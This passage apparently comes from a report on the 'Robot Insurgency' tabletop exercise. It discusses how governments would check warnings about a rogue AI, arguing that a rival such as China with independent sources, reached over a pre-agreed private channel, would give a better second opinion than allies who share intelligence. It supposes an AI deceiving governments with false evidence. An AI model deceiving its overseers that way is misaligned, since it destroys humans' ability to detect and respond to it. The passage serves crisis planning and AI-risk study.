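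Allied governments' judgements would not really be independent, because they share intelligence and an AI might fool them all with the same false evidence. A second opinion would be more useful from a rival with its own sources. In all four runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise, players thought that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital and that a private channel set up in advance would help. For that channel to be useful in the first hours, the two governments would have to agree beforehand what evidence to exchange. Each would be reluctant to reveal how it monitors the other's networks, but without that information the other might not believe its warning.
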